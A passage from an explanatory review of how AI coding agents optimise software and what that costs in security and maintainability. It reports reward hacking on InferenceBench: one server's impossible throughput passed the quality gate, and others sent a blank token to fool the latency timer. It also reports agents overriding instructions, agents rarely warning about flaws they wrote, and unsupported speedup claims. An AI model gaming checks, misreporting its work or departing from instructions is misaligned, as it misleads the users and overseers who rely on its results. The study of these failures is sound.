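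Most of the gains were legitimate. After the audit, each agent's geometric mean speedup on tasks with a valid result was between 3.1x and 9.9x. Speedups would usually be smaller on real software, which has not been deliberately slowed down.

### Optimising a language-model server

The agents in *InferenceBench* (2026) had more freedom. Each had two hours to set up a server that answers requests using a language model and make it as fast as possible. The main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, has about seven billion parameters and ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The agents could install any software, change the settings, store the model's numbers in a smaller format or write their own server.

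The benchmark has four scenarios. The first measures how long a user waits for the first token (a word or part of a word) after sending a long prompt. The second measures the time per token in a long answer. The third measures how many requests the server completes per second with up to 64 at once, and the fourth combines all three measures. Fifteen agents attempted each scenario three times, for 180 runs in total.

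A smaller or damaged language model is often faster but gives worse answers, so every server had to pass a *quality gate* by scoring at least 95% as well as the original model on 500 multiple-choice questions. For the *integrity gate*, another AI agent checked each run's records and files for forbidden methods, such as returning answers prepared in advance. A run that failed either gate was scored as a 1x speedup.

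| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both gates | 117 | 65.0% |
| Failed or did not complete the quality gate | 34 | 18.9% |
| Server did not work at the end | 18 | 10.0% |
| Flagged by the integrity gate | 11 | 6.1% |

Of the 34 runs in the second row, 23 scored too low and 11 never finished the test, so ordinary failures were much more common than cheating. Some agents found a fast configuration but kept changing it and ended up with a server that no longer worked. The servers Claude Opus 4.6 submitted had an average speedup of 3.89x, but the average would have been 7.77x if it had submitted the best valid configuration from each run.

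One of the 11 flagged runs reported that its server produced 118 million tokens per second and took 6.4 nanoseconds for each. This is impossible because the model's seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which an H100 needs about 4 milliseconds to read once. Smaller number formats and methods that produce several tokens per reading can reduce the time per token by a modest factor, but the reported time was more than 600,000 times shorter than 4 milliseconds.

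That server nevertheless passed the quality gate. The original model had answered 128 of the 500 questions correctly, so the threshold was 95% of that, or 121.6, and the server scored 122. It seems to have returned text in the expected form without doing all the work needed to generate long answers. The quality gate could not detect this because it tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the speed test timed the production of long texts.

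Two other runs, by different OpenAI models, falsified the time to the first token. Their servers sent a blank piece of text immediately and only then started to process the prompt, so a user would have waited just as long for the first real word. The timer recorded less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 for the baseline and around 240 for the better legitimate servers. The model still produced its normal answer afterwards, so the quality of the answer need not have fallen.

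A high score didn't require cheating. The study also tested conventional search programs, which try combinations of documented server settings and can't invent a new way to respond to the timer. The best one achieved an overall speedup of 11.53x in two hours, compared with 8.08x for the best agent.

### What a minimum quality threshold protects

A minimum threshold turns an unmeasured property into a constraint that the optimiser must satisfy while improving the target metric. This is often sensible, and it blocks the easiest way to make a language model faster, which is to ruin the quality of its output. But the optimiser can still trade any quality above the threshold for speed.

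Suppose an agent can compress the model to different degrees:

| Version (invented figures) | Correct answers of 500 | Time per token | Passes at 121.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 128 | 10 ms | yes |
| Lightly compressed | 127 | 8 ms | yes |
| Heavily compressed | 122 | 5 ms | yes |
| Very heavily compressed | 121 | 4 ms | no |

An optimiser that chooses by score will pick the third version. The owner may have preferred the second, which is faster than the original and hardly less accurate, but its five extra correct answers don't count towards the score. The reported result is a 2x speedup that "passed the quality check", with no mention that the model lost nearly as much accuracy as the check allows.

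A threshold on an average can also hide a complete loss in one area. If six of the original model's 128 correct answers were about law, a server that got every law question wrong and answered everything else as before would score 122 and pass. A server could also pass while doing worse at things multiple-choice questions do not measure, such as keeping long answers coherent, refusing dangerous requests and writing in other languages.

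Small losses are also hard to measure. A model that answers 25.6% of questions correctly will get 128 of 500 right on average, but its score will typically vary by about 10 between random sets of questions, which is more than the permitted loss of six. *InferenceBench* reduces this problem by giving the original model and the optimised server the same questions, but a score of 122 still can't establish that the loss on other questions is below 5%.

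In practice, the agents in this benchmark seldom traded accuracy for speed right down to the allowed minimum. The researchers rescored all the runs with thresholds between 60% and 97%. At every threshold they tried up to 95%, 117 runs passed both gates, and at 97%, 116 did. If agents had been giving up accuracy until they reached the 95% threshold, many passing runs would have scored just above it and failed at 97%, but only one did. Lowering the threshold admitted none of the failed runs, which suggests that most of them had lost far more than a few correct answers.

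The agents may have stayed clear of the pass threshold because they explored so little. The typical run tried only one set of non-default options for its server software in two hours. A more thorough optimiser would be more likely to find the fastest version that still passes.

The researchers gave three older Claude models up to eight hours to see whether extra time helped. Claude Opus 4.5's average speedup rose from 2.42x after one hour to 3.37x after two, then fell to 3.24x after eight. The researchers attribute the decline partly to more failed and invalid runs, including some flagged for reward hacking, and suggest that extra time gives agents more opportunity to pursue the score at the expense of the task. The evidence is weak because the decline of 0.13x is much smaller than the two-hour figure's standard error of 0.98.

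## Repeated requests for efficiency and the security of the result

The agents in GSO and *InferenceBench* worked on code that was timed and had to pass checks. Programmers also optimise code less formally, by asking a language model for a faster version and then repeatedly asking it to improve the result. This process doesn't measure speed or security unless somebody adds a check. Researchers have studied its effect on security by starting with programs that had no known vulnerabilities and examining the code after every round.

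### Ten safe programs and four kinds of request

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten programs in C and Java that do security-critical jobs, such as allocating memory, checking login tokens and building database queries. They confirmed through expert review and static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it, that the programs were free of known vulnerabilities. They then gave each program to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, with one of four kinds of prompt:

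- **Efficiency:** make the code faster or reduce its memory use, while keeping the same functionality.
- **Features:** add something, such as support for several login methods.
- **Security:** find and fix vulnerabilities.
- **Unspecified:** "Please improve this code", or similar.

The model's output became the input for the next prompt of the same kind, for ten rounds, with no human changes in between. With ten programs and four kinds of prompt, this produced 400 outputs. The researchers examined each one with static-analysis tools and by hand, and rated the severity of every vulnerability.

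| Kind of prompt | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Share concerning memory safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 | 42.7% |
| Features | 158 | 29 | 12.6% |
| Security | 38 | 7 | 15.8% |
| Unspecified | 67 | 14 | 19.4% |

Feature prompts led to the most vulnerabilities overall, but efficiency prompts led to the most critical ones. Memory-safety faults, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, were the largest group under efficiency prompts. Access-control faults, which include the deleted permission check in the 12 ms example, accounted for only two of the 124 vulnerabilities (1.6%) under efficiency prompts.

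Security prompts did the least harm, and 27% of the rounds that used them produced a net improvement. These improvements came mostly in the first three rounds, and later rounds tended to cancel them. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic library calls with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that did not work together properly.

### From a missing bounds check to a faulty memory pool

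One of the ten programs was a safe memory-allocation function. In the first round of efficiency prompts, GPT-4o removed the checks that the program stays within its allocated memory (bounds checking). By round 3 the code reused memory unsafely. By round 5 it had static buffers, which are fixed areas of memory that several threads can overwrite at the same time. In round 7 the model wrote its own memory pool, with several use-after-free faults, and by round 10 the code contained complex pointer arithmetic that risked buffer overflows.

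A memory pool is a standard optimisation that reserves one large block of memory in advance and hands out pieces of it, which can be faster than asking the system for each piece. A use-after-free fault occurs when a program keeps using a piece after giving it back. Suppose a server's pool gives slot 3 to Ann's session. When Ann logs out, the slot returns to the pool, but the logging code still holds its address. The pool then gives slot 3 to Ben, and the logging code writes Ann's logout time over Ben's data. A test that opens and closes one session at a time would pass, because no other session has reused the slot when the late write happens.

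Like the length check in the debloating example, the removed bounds check is hard to notice if no test uses an oversized input.

### How far the figures point to efficiency as the cause

Shukla and colleagues do not report running times, so their experiment doesn't show that the "optimised" code was faster. Losing some of the safeguards may have sped up the code, which would make those losses hidden costs as defined earlier, but losing others may not have made it any faster.

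The study also has no control group in which the model rewrites the code without trying to improve it, for example by renaming variables and rearranging functions. Its results therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from asking for speed and how much from rewriting the code ten times. The unspecified prompts are a rough substitute for this control. They led to 57 fewer vulnerabilities than the efficiency prompts, and memory-safety faults account for 40 of that difference (13 against 53). This fits the idea that a model asked for speed removes memory safeguards. It also suggests that the effect depends on the language, because C leaves bounds checks and the release of memory to the programmer, while Java handles both automatically.

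The comparison with feature prompts is weaker. The difference between 37 and 29 critical vulnerabilities does not reliably rank the two kinds of prompt, because counts of about this size would often differ by eight by chance even if every fault arose independently. The faults are not independent, since each output is a rewrite of the one before and can inherit its faults. The paper's regression analysis nevertheless treats the 400 outputs as separate observations. It finds that vulnerabilities rise with code complexity, and that efficiency prompts have a further effect after allowing for complexity. Both results look more certain than 40 chains of rewrites from ten programs can justify.

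The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the programs began with no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The paper does not give the baseline count used to calculate the increase.

The other difficulty concerns the averages. The paper reports 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. With 40 outputs per round, this adds up to

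80 × 2.1 + 200 × 4.7 + 120 × 6.2 = 1,852

which is almost five times the stated total of 387 distinct vulnerabilities. Both figures can be right if the averages count a fault again in every round where it is still present, while the total counts it once. A typical fault would then last for about five rounds. On this reading, faults accumulate, but more slowly as the rounds go on: the average rises by about 0.7 per round between the early and middle rounds, and by about 0.4 per round between the middle and late ones. Shukla and colleagues describe the opposite, an acceleration in later rounds.

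The researchers excluded human review to study a worst case, and they say developers would probably catch some of these faults. Their results support a fairly narrow claim, that when GPT-4o was repeatedly asked for speed and left unsupervised, it removed memory safeguards from programs that had them. The results do not show that efficiency is a more dangerous goal than others, or how large the effect is in ordinary work.

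### A second experiment with a different ranking

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 small Python and Java programs. They also used four kinds of prompt, giving 96 chains of rewrites per model, and each chain also ran for ten rounds. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to the static-analysis tool Semgrep.

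| Kind of prompt | Chains that became less secure | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| Unspecified | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Performance | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Security | 28.6% | 36.4 |

Here, asking for performance did less harm than asking for unspecified improvements. The kinds of prompt that led the model to change more code did more harm, but within each kind, the amount of change was only weakly correlated with the loss of security (0.07 to 0.16). The ranking may therefore not mean that rewriting matters more than the goal.

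The difference in languages may explain part of the disagreement with Shukla and colleagues, since Python, like Java, prevents most of the memory faults that dominated their efficiency group. The two studies also used different measures, with Chen and colleagues counting each chain that gained vulnerabilities once, regardless of how many it gained.

The breakdown by kind of prompt is also inconsistent. With 24 chains for each kind, every percentage should correspond to a whole number of chains, but none does. The four rates average 41.0%, but with equal groups they should average 43.7%, the overall rate. The breakdown may come from a different set of runs, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the finding that all four kinds of prompt led to some losses.

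The losses were smaller when Chen and colleagues tested other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The number of these vulnerabilities increased in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average number per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, stayed almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. By this measure, most programs were no less secure after ten rounds, though Semgrep detects only known fault patterns.

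*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) partly tests rewriting without a performance goal. It compares a single request for a program with a series of three requests that lead to the same program. In one version of the series, the model first writes the code and then restructures it for clarity or modularity.

| Result | Claude Opus 4, one request | Claude Opus 4, restructured | GPT-5, one request | GPT-5, restructured |
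|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 51.9% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Works but is insecure | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.9% | 10.5% |

Although restructuring broke some programs, it did not increase the share that worked but were insecure. This suggests that a little rewriting does not by itself make working code insecure. It is weaker evidence about ten rounds of rewriting, and the models were restructuring unvetted code they had just written.

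### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the efficiency prompts with models released in 2026. The closest replication, *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, and asked them to repair code instead of making it faster. Each model wrote configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from text descriptions. A checker then listed the security problems, and the model had up to five rounds to fix them.

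In 13.8% of 5,968 such sequences, a repair caused at least one security check to fail that had passed in the previous round. On a stricter count, the rate was 3.3%. For example, if two storage areas are encrypted and the model's next version encrypts only one, the first count includes this as a loss, but the stricter count does not, because the encryption check still passes for one of them. Agyekum and Santos consider the stricter figure more defensible, but it leaves out real losses like this one, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

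Later rounds restored about 37% of the lost checks, and the average share of checks passed rose from 73% to 83%. Rounds that lost a check changed 2.6 times as many lines as other rounds, so here large rewrites did coincide with a loss of security.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive generations of models and found that newer ones write safer code overall, but the newest proprietary models did worse than their predecessors on memory and integer weaknesses. In Shukla and colleagues' study, memory faults were the main problem when prompts asked for efficiency, so this problem may persist in newer models.

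In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested one way that security losses could build up over several rounds. In real C and C++ projects, they removed a section of code where a mistake could cause a known memory fault, and asked agents to write it again. They used two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere had the necessary safeguards, such as bounds checks, and one in which it did not. They then ran a known exploit against the result.

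GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the exploit in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe, and in 42% when it was not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. Deleting a bounds check in one round could therefore make the next round's code less safe, because the model imitates the unguarded code.

The same experiment suggests that safe code has a protective effect, which should help keep a vetted program secure through its first few rounds. Sun and colleagues studied only one step and did not ask for faster code, so whether losses compound in this way remains untested.

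### Asking for security and enforcing it

The efficiency prompts included an instruction to keep the program's functionality but none about security. In several studies, adding a request for security helped but did not reliably produce secure code. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 100% in projects with safe examples but only to 68% in those with unsafe ones. In *SecureForge* (2026), leading models were told to write secure code, but more than 13% of their programs that passed the tests were still vulnerable, even when the prompt named the types of weakness to avoid.

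Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written, and the agents identified the fault in about 70% of cases. They seldom warned the user about it without being asked to review the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Chen and colleagues built a system that rejects code if it loses a safeguard. Before each round, the system lists the parts of the program that matter for security. It finds some by name, such as functions beginning with `validate_` or `sanitize_`. It finds others by tracing how user input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, and noting which functions check the input on the way. It also applies general rules, such as requiring every database query to keep user input separate from its commands.

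The model then writes a new version, which has to pass four checks:

1. All the tests pass.
2. Static analysis finds no increase in serious vulnerabilities.
3. The number of changed lines stays within a limit.
4. The listed safeguards are still present, or the model has replaced them with something equivalent.

If a version fails, the system gives the model the reason and lets it try again. If the retries run out, the system keeps the previous version. It also stores lessons from failed attempts, such as a warning against deleting validation functions, and includes them in later prompts.

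The researchers used GPT-5-Nano to compare this system with simpler protections. They ran Semgrep and also had Claude Opus 4.5 look for *latent* losses, meaning safeguards removed or weakened without triggering a static-analysis rule.

| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (Semgrep) | Chains with more latent security defects (model review) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
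| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Reject code that fails tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject code with new Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both of these gates | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

The middle column contains zeros because those gates reject any version in which Semgrep finds an increase. The last column is more informative, since the reviewing model was not used to accept or reject code. General security advice made almost no difference in that column, improving the result for two chains if each method ran on 96.

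Chen and colleagues argue that gating on static analysis alone made matters worse, perhaps because the model made larger changes after a clean scan. They did not test this explanation, and the increase from 12.5% to 20.8% amounts to about eight chains, which could be chance. The fall to 2.1% under the full system is more convincing, although it depends on the judgement of a single reviewing model.

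In one of their examples, the model was asked to optimise performance and replaced code that handled specific errors with code that caught every error and did nothing, so failures would go unnoticed. Semgrep had no rule against this. In another, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that validated user input. The program lost a second line of defence, but the queries that used the input were still protected against injection.

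The system's protection rejected 39% of the versions the model proposed and reduced the share of requested changes that were completed from 100% to 77%. The test programs averaged 124 lines, and finding safeguards would probably be harder in a large project.

A further test gave the model the list of safeguards only as guidance and did not use it to reject code. The share of chains with more serious vulnerabilities fell from 11.5% to 2.5%, and the model still completed every task. Naming the particular safeguards was therefore much more effective than general advice about security. Chen and colleagues do not report latent defects for this version, so it is unclear how much the guidance helped with losses that Semgrep cannot detect.

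The strictest form of enforcement is a mathematical proof. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrite code for speed and must prove in the proof language Lean that the new version is equivalent to the old one. The proof covers every input, including those missing from the tests, such as an overlong name or an unauthorised request. Like the compiler proofs, though, it guarantees only that the compared behaviour is unchanged, and the comparison may leave out running time and data left in memory.

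### Agents that override instructions in favour of security

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, found that models sometimes depart from their instructions in favour of security, although the evidence so far might suggest the reverse. The researchers gave agents instructions that favoured one value over another, then had them complete 12 coding tasks in a row, with comments in the code that argued for the opposite value. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each condition.

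One pair of values was efficiency and security. The agent, working on a payment service, had instructions to save time by trusting an earlier login check and not to check the user's login token again before a sensitive operation. The code contained comments in favour of the extra check. GPT-5 mini added the forbidden check more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 almost always left it out.

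The researchers also reversed the test. The instructions required the check, and the comments gave reasons against it, including the roughly 150 ms it added to each call. All three models kept the check in nearly every case.

The results for the other two pairs were similar, with one exception. Under pressure from comments, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often refused to write passwords into the source code or to export personal data without anonymising it, even though their instructions required both. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data after comments that anonymising it would make the data less useful.

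These agents evidently do not treat security as just more overhead to cut, but the instructions that protected the login check were much more explicit than a request to keep the same functionality. They were about 300 lines long and included the name of the function the agent had to call and an example for each of the 12 tasks. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a list of specific safeguards works better than general advice. The agents were also writing new functions, and they were not timed or scored in a way that rewarded leaving the check out.

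## Performance changes by coding agents in open-source projects

Most of the agents described so far worked on tasks that researchers had set. Peng and colleagues studied the performance changes that agents submit to open-source projects. They compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 that showed no sign of AI involvement, examining what the changes did to the code and what the contributors had measured.

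### How the researchers chose the changes

The study began with 1.6 million pull requests to 2,807 projects on GitHub, submitted between December 2024 and June 2026. A pull request counted as an agent's work if it came from a known agent account, such as Devin's, or carried another clear sign, such as a branch name beginning with "codex/". The researchers left out changes that people had written with visible help from AI, but the human group may still include AI-assisted changes that left no trace.

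A language model classified pull requests whose titles did not mark them as performance changes. Agents submitted 1,356 performance changes, or 1.7% of all their pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which confirmed performance fixes manually, found almost the same share, with 1,262 fixes among 71,677 agent pull requests.

After removing unusable records, Peng and colleagues kept all 1,130 remaining agent changes. For each week, they randomly selected as many human changes as there were agent changes, so both groups cover the same period. They did not match the groups by project or programming language, so agents and people may have worked on different kinds of software.

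Three language models then sorted the changes into 59 kinds of optimisation, such as caching. The researchers kept a label if at least two models agreed on it, which was the case for 92% of the changes. Agents and people used similar techniques. In both groups, about a third of the changes concerned memory and data layout, and about a fifth improved an algorithm.

One researcher checked 100 pull requests by hand and found that 83% of those classified as performance changes were classified correctly. About one in six changes in the sample may therefore have another purpose.

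### Merge rates and growth in code

Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the human ones. The gap may reflect worse code from agents, distrust of them, or a preference for contributors the maintainers already know. Among merged changes, the median wait was 5 hours for agents' work and 19 hours for human work. The researchers caution that neither merge rates nor waiting times directly measure the quality of a change or the effort spent reviewing it.

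To look for effects on maintainability, they measured every changed file before and after. This was possible for 2,029 of the 2,260 pull requests.

| Median per pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added or deleted | 130.5 | 81 |
| Growth in lines of code per file | 1.70% | 0.87% |
| Growth in number of functions per file | 0.50% | 0.00% |

In a 500-line file, growth of 1.70% is between eight and nine lines, and 0.87% is just over four. The two groups overlap heavily. If someone drew one change from each group at random, the agent's would show more growth in lines about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half. A minority of the agents' changes enlarged files by much more than either percentage.

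The difference came mainly from two kinds of work. In build and infrastructure changes, such as reorganising a project so that less of it needs recompiling, agents' files grew by a median of 2.43%, compared with 0.21% for people's. In network, database and data-access changes, the figures were 2.74% and 1.05%. No other kind of optimisation showed a statistically significant difference.

The study also found no significant difference between agents and people in how their changes affected average *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. A higher number means more cases for a programmer to understand and test.

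*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier pilot study of 407 pull requests, found no significant difference between agents' and humans' changes in any of these structural measures. About 40% of the agents' changes and 42% of the humans' changes increased average complexity.

All this is weak evidence that agents' optimisations harm maintainability. There is typically little extra code, and some of it may be well organised. The comparison is also between agents and people, so it cannot show whether optimisation itself makes code harder to maintain.

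Serious damage can also leave the indicators unchanged or even improve them. The `greet` function in the debloating example has one `if`, the length check, so its complexity is 2. When the tool deletes the check, complexity falls to 1 and the function shrinks from nine lines to five. By both measures it is now easier to maintain, although an overlong name can overwrite memory.

Other changes can make code harder to read without affecting the indicators. For example, `n % 8 == 0` and `(n & 7) == 0` both test whether a whole number is divisible by 8. Each condition takes up one line and adds the same complexity, but many programmers would find the second harder to read. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators do not measure readability, duplicated code or effects on a project's architecture.

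### A faster loop that is harder to check

SysLLMatic, the language-model system described in the first section, provides examples of what optimised code looks like. Peng and colleagues print one from a numerical benchmark called SciMark2. The original loop passes along a row of a grid and replaces each number with a weighted combination of itself and its four neighbours. With shorter variable names, it reads:

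```java
for (int j = 1; j < n; j++)
    g[j] = a * (up[j] + down[j] + g[j-1] + g[j+1]) + b * g[j];
```

SysLLMatic applied *loop unrolling*, which does the work of several rounds of a loop in one:

```java
int j;
for (j = 1; j < n - 1; j += 2) {
    double v1 = a * (up[j] + down[j] + g[j-1] + g[j+1]) + b * g[j];
    double v2 = a * (up[j+1] + down[j+1] + g[j] + g[j+2]) + b * g[j+1];
    g[j] = v1;
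    g[j+1] = v2;
}
if (j < n)
    g[j] = a * (up[j] + down[j] + g[j-1] + g[j+1]) + b * g[j];
```

The extra `if` raises the complexity of this fragment from 2 to 3. The formula also now appears three times, so a programmer who corrects one copy has to remember the other two, but the complexity score does not measure this duplication.

As printed, the new version also performs a different calculation. The original loop updates `g[j]` before it calculates `g[j+1]`, so `g[j+1]` uses the new value of `g[j]`. The unrolled loop calculates `v2` before it stores `v1`, so `g[j+1]` uses the old value.

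For example, take a row containing 4, 0, 0, 0, with zeros in the rows above and below, a = 0.25, b = 0 and n = 3:

| Version | `g[1]` | `g[2]` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 × (4 + 0) = 1 | 0.25 × (1 + 0) = 0.25 |
| Unrolled | 0.25 × (4 + 0) = 1 | 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 0 |

The routine makes many passes over the grid. Both versions would normally approach the same final values, but their results can differ after a fixed number of passes. The change may account for some of the speedup, because the processor no longer has to finish one number before starting the next. Peng and colleagues reviewed by hand all the outputs that had passed the tests and report no discrepancies in SciMark2, so both the tests and the review seem to have missed this one.

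Their review found two other faults that the tests had missed. One of 145 small C++ programs that passed had lost its core function. The optimised version of PMD, a tool that analyses Java code, gave different output for two of 601 files. In GraphChi, another application in the study, the tests exercised only 26% of the branches in the classes that SysLLMatic had modified.

In BioJava, a library for biological data, SysLLMatic replaced a loop that handled protein sequences one at a time with a pool of threads that handle several at once. Latency improved 3.62x and energy use 2.15x, but the program used more than twice as many processor cycles. Anyone who edits the code later also has to keep the tasks independent, and cyclomatic complexity doesn't measure the risk of failing to do so. For example, if a programmer adds a shared counter, two threads can both read 7 and both store 8, so the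 program loses a count.

Across the five large Java applications in the study, the change in average complexity ranged from −0.95% to +21.05%. The number of functions per file rose by 1.5% to 10.8%, which may have made some code easier to read by dividing it into smaller parts. SysLLMatic's prompts included goals for performance but none for maintainability.

### What happens to agents' code later

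A more direct way to judge maintainability is to track how much work code needs after it is merged. Several studies from 2026 do this for code written by agents in general, but not for performance changes specifically.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that developers modified agent-generated files less often than human-written ones and made smaller changes to them. People did about 83% of the maintenance on the agent-generated files. The low rate of modification may mean that the code was stable, but it may also mean that few people used it or that programmers avoided code they did not understand.

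*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that the same code by Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on the method used. Results also vary by project. In one, later commits had modified 17% of 332 lines from human-supervised work and 93% of 296 human lines. In another, they had modified 73% of 30 human-supervised lines and 1.3% of 1,068 human lines. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that a file's size and recent history are better predictors of whether it will change than the content of the agent's code.

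*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measured how hard it was to build on earlier work, rather than counting modifications. Agents attempted a follow-up task in a project that already contained either a person's change or an agent's version of it. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, starting from agent code lowered the success rate more often than starting from human code did. Standard maintainability metrics explained little of the difference, and the clearest sign of it in the code was a subtle drift in behaviour.

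This makes the small differences in length and complexity even less informative, since code can be normal on both measures and still be harder to build on. The experiment used only agents for the follow-up work, so it does not show how hard human programmers would find the same code to work with.

### What contributors measure

An owner who cannot inspect every line may rely on the evidence that comes with a change. In the pilot, which ended in August 2025, 45.7% of the agents' pull requests and 63.6% of the human ones included some evidence for their performance claim. In the larger study, the figures were 82.3% and 80.6%, so the agents no longer trailed the humans.

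The evidence that a change improves performance is often an argument rather than a measurement. For example, a contributor may point out that building a long text piece by piece copies the earlier text each time, so doubling the number of pieces roughly quadruples the work. This is a good reason to expect an improvement, but it does not show that users will notice one. Such arguments were the main evidence in 51.4% of the agents' validated changes and 39.3% of the human ones.

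Coding agents increasingly use benchmarks to validate their performance changes. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated changes and 49.4% of human ones. A year later, the shares were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for humans. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to write convincing reports without measuring performance any better. In the pilot, one agent claimed a 7,400x speedup without supplying any benchmark code.

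Among changes with some validation, only about half gave a performance figure:

| Figure reported | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Any performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Latency or running time | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Memory | 16.9% | 19.0% |
| Size of the finished program or bundle | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| Energy or cost | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Of the 878 changes that included a figure, 57% included only one. A maintainer would typically learn that the program had become faster, but nothing about its memory or energy use.

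The researchers looked more closely at the extra memory used by caching and buffering. They found 96 such changes with a reported gain in running time, throughput or data transfer. Of these, 67 had no memory figure, 12 had a reported improvement in memory use, and only 17 (17.7%) had a reported worsening. People and agents left out this drawback about equally often, reporting it for 17.1% and 18.2% of their changes respectively.

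These figures do not show that the other caches used a harmful amount of memory. A small cache may use almost none, and a contributor may have measured memory use without reporting it. The software that extracted the figures also could not read screenshots or linked reports, and it was wrong about roughly one in eight of the pull requests in which it detected a figure. The researchers did not run any of the code, so they could not have detected tricks like those in the GSO benchmark.

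The study looked for nine types of performance figure, from latency to build time, and did not cover security. A pull request that deleted a permission check and reported the time saved would therefore count as a change with good quantitative evidence.

Contributors also do not always extend the tests to protect their changes. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an earlier analysis of 570 human-written performance fixes, only 15% of which included a test change. The discussion covered maintainability or readability in a minority of cases.

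### Asking for one quality and measuring the others

In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) tested whether improving one quality of code damages others. Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude 4 Sonnet, tried to fix real bugs in Python projects, and all three succeeded on the same 17. The researchers then asked each model to rewrite those fixes four times, to improve maintainability, security, running time or memory use.

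They ran the project's tests on every rewrite and measured its running time and memory use. They also scanned the code with CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, using 39 rules for maintainability and 46 for security. Their detailed results for two of the models show what happened when the request was for speed:

| After a request for speed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that still fixed the bug | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
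| Fewer maintainability findings | 1 | 8 |
| Same number | 5 | 7 |
| More | 4 | 0 |
| Fewer security findings | 0 | 2 |
| Same number | 9 | 13 |
| More | 1 | 0 |

Most of Claude 4 Sonnet's counts did not change. Security findings mostly stayed the same, and maintainability findings rose for some models and fell for others. The more common problem, which a test suite can detect, was that the rewrite no longer fixed the bug.

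The study's most striking comparison is much weaker than it looks because it depends largely on one bug. Across the 17 bugs, each model's original fixes drew more than 400 maintainability recommendations, compared with 30 for the human fixes. But a bug in the data library xarray accounts for 386 to 392 of each model's recommendations, and without it each model has about 30 to 40. The xarray count also fell by roughly half in every rewrite that still worked, whichever quality the researchers had requested, so the request does not explain the improvement.

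Conditions on the test laptop may explain much of the apparent trade-off between speed and memory in GPT-4o's results. All ten of its working rewrites for speed ran faster and used more memory, with one rising from 21 to 177 megabytes. But these fixes were unrelated to one another and all ended up between 168 and 223 megabytes, which would be an odd coincidence if the code were responsible. The model's fixes also ran faster when the request was for maintainability or less memory. Sun and colleagues note that they did not record the laptop's background load.

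The experiment is mild evidence against the idea that asking models for faster code routinely damages security or maintainability. However, it covered only short bug fixes that all three models could handle, which left little room for ambitious optimisation. CodeQL also detects specific faults and does not measure how easy code is to read.

### What one company checks

A company can set stricter conditions than an open-source project with volunteer reviewers. *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code* (Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues) describes BitsEvolve, an optimiser that the software-monitoring company Datadog built for internal use. BitsEvolve generates many variants of a function, tests them for correctness and scores them with a benchmark. Engineers refine the benchmarks and review what matters. Datadog also plans to test each new version in production, but had not connected that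 step when it published the account.

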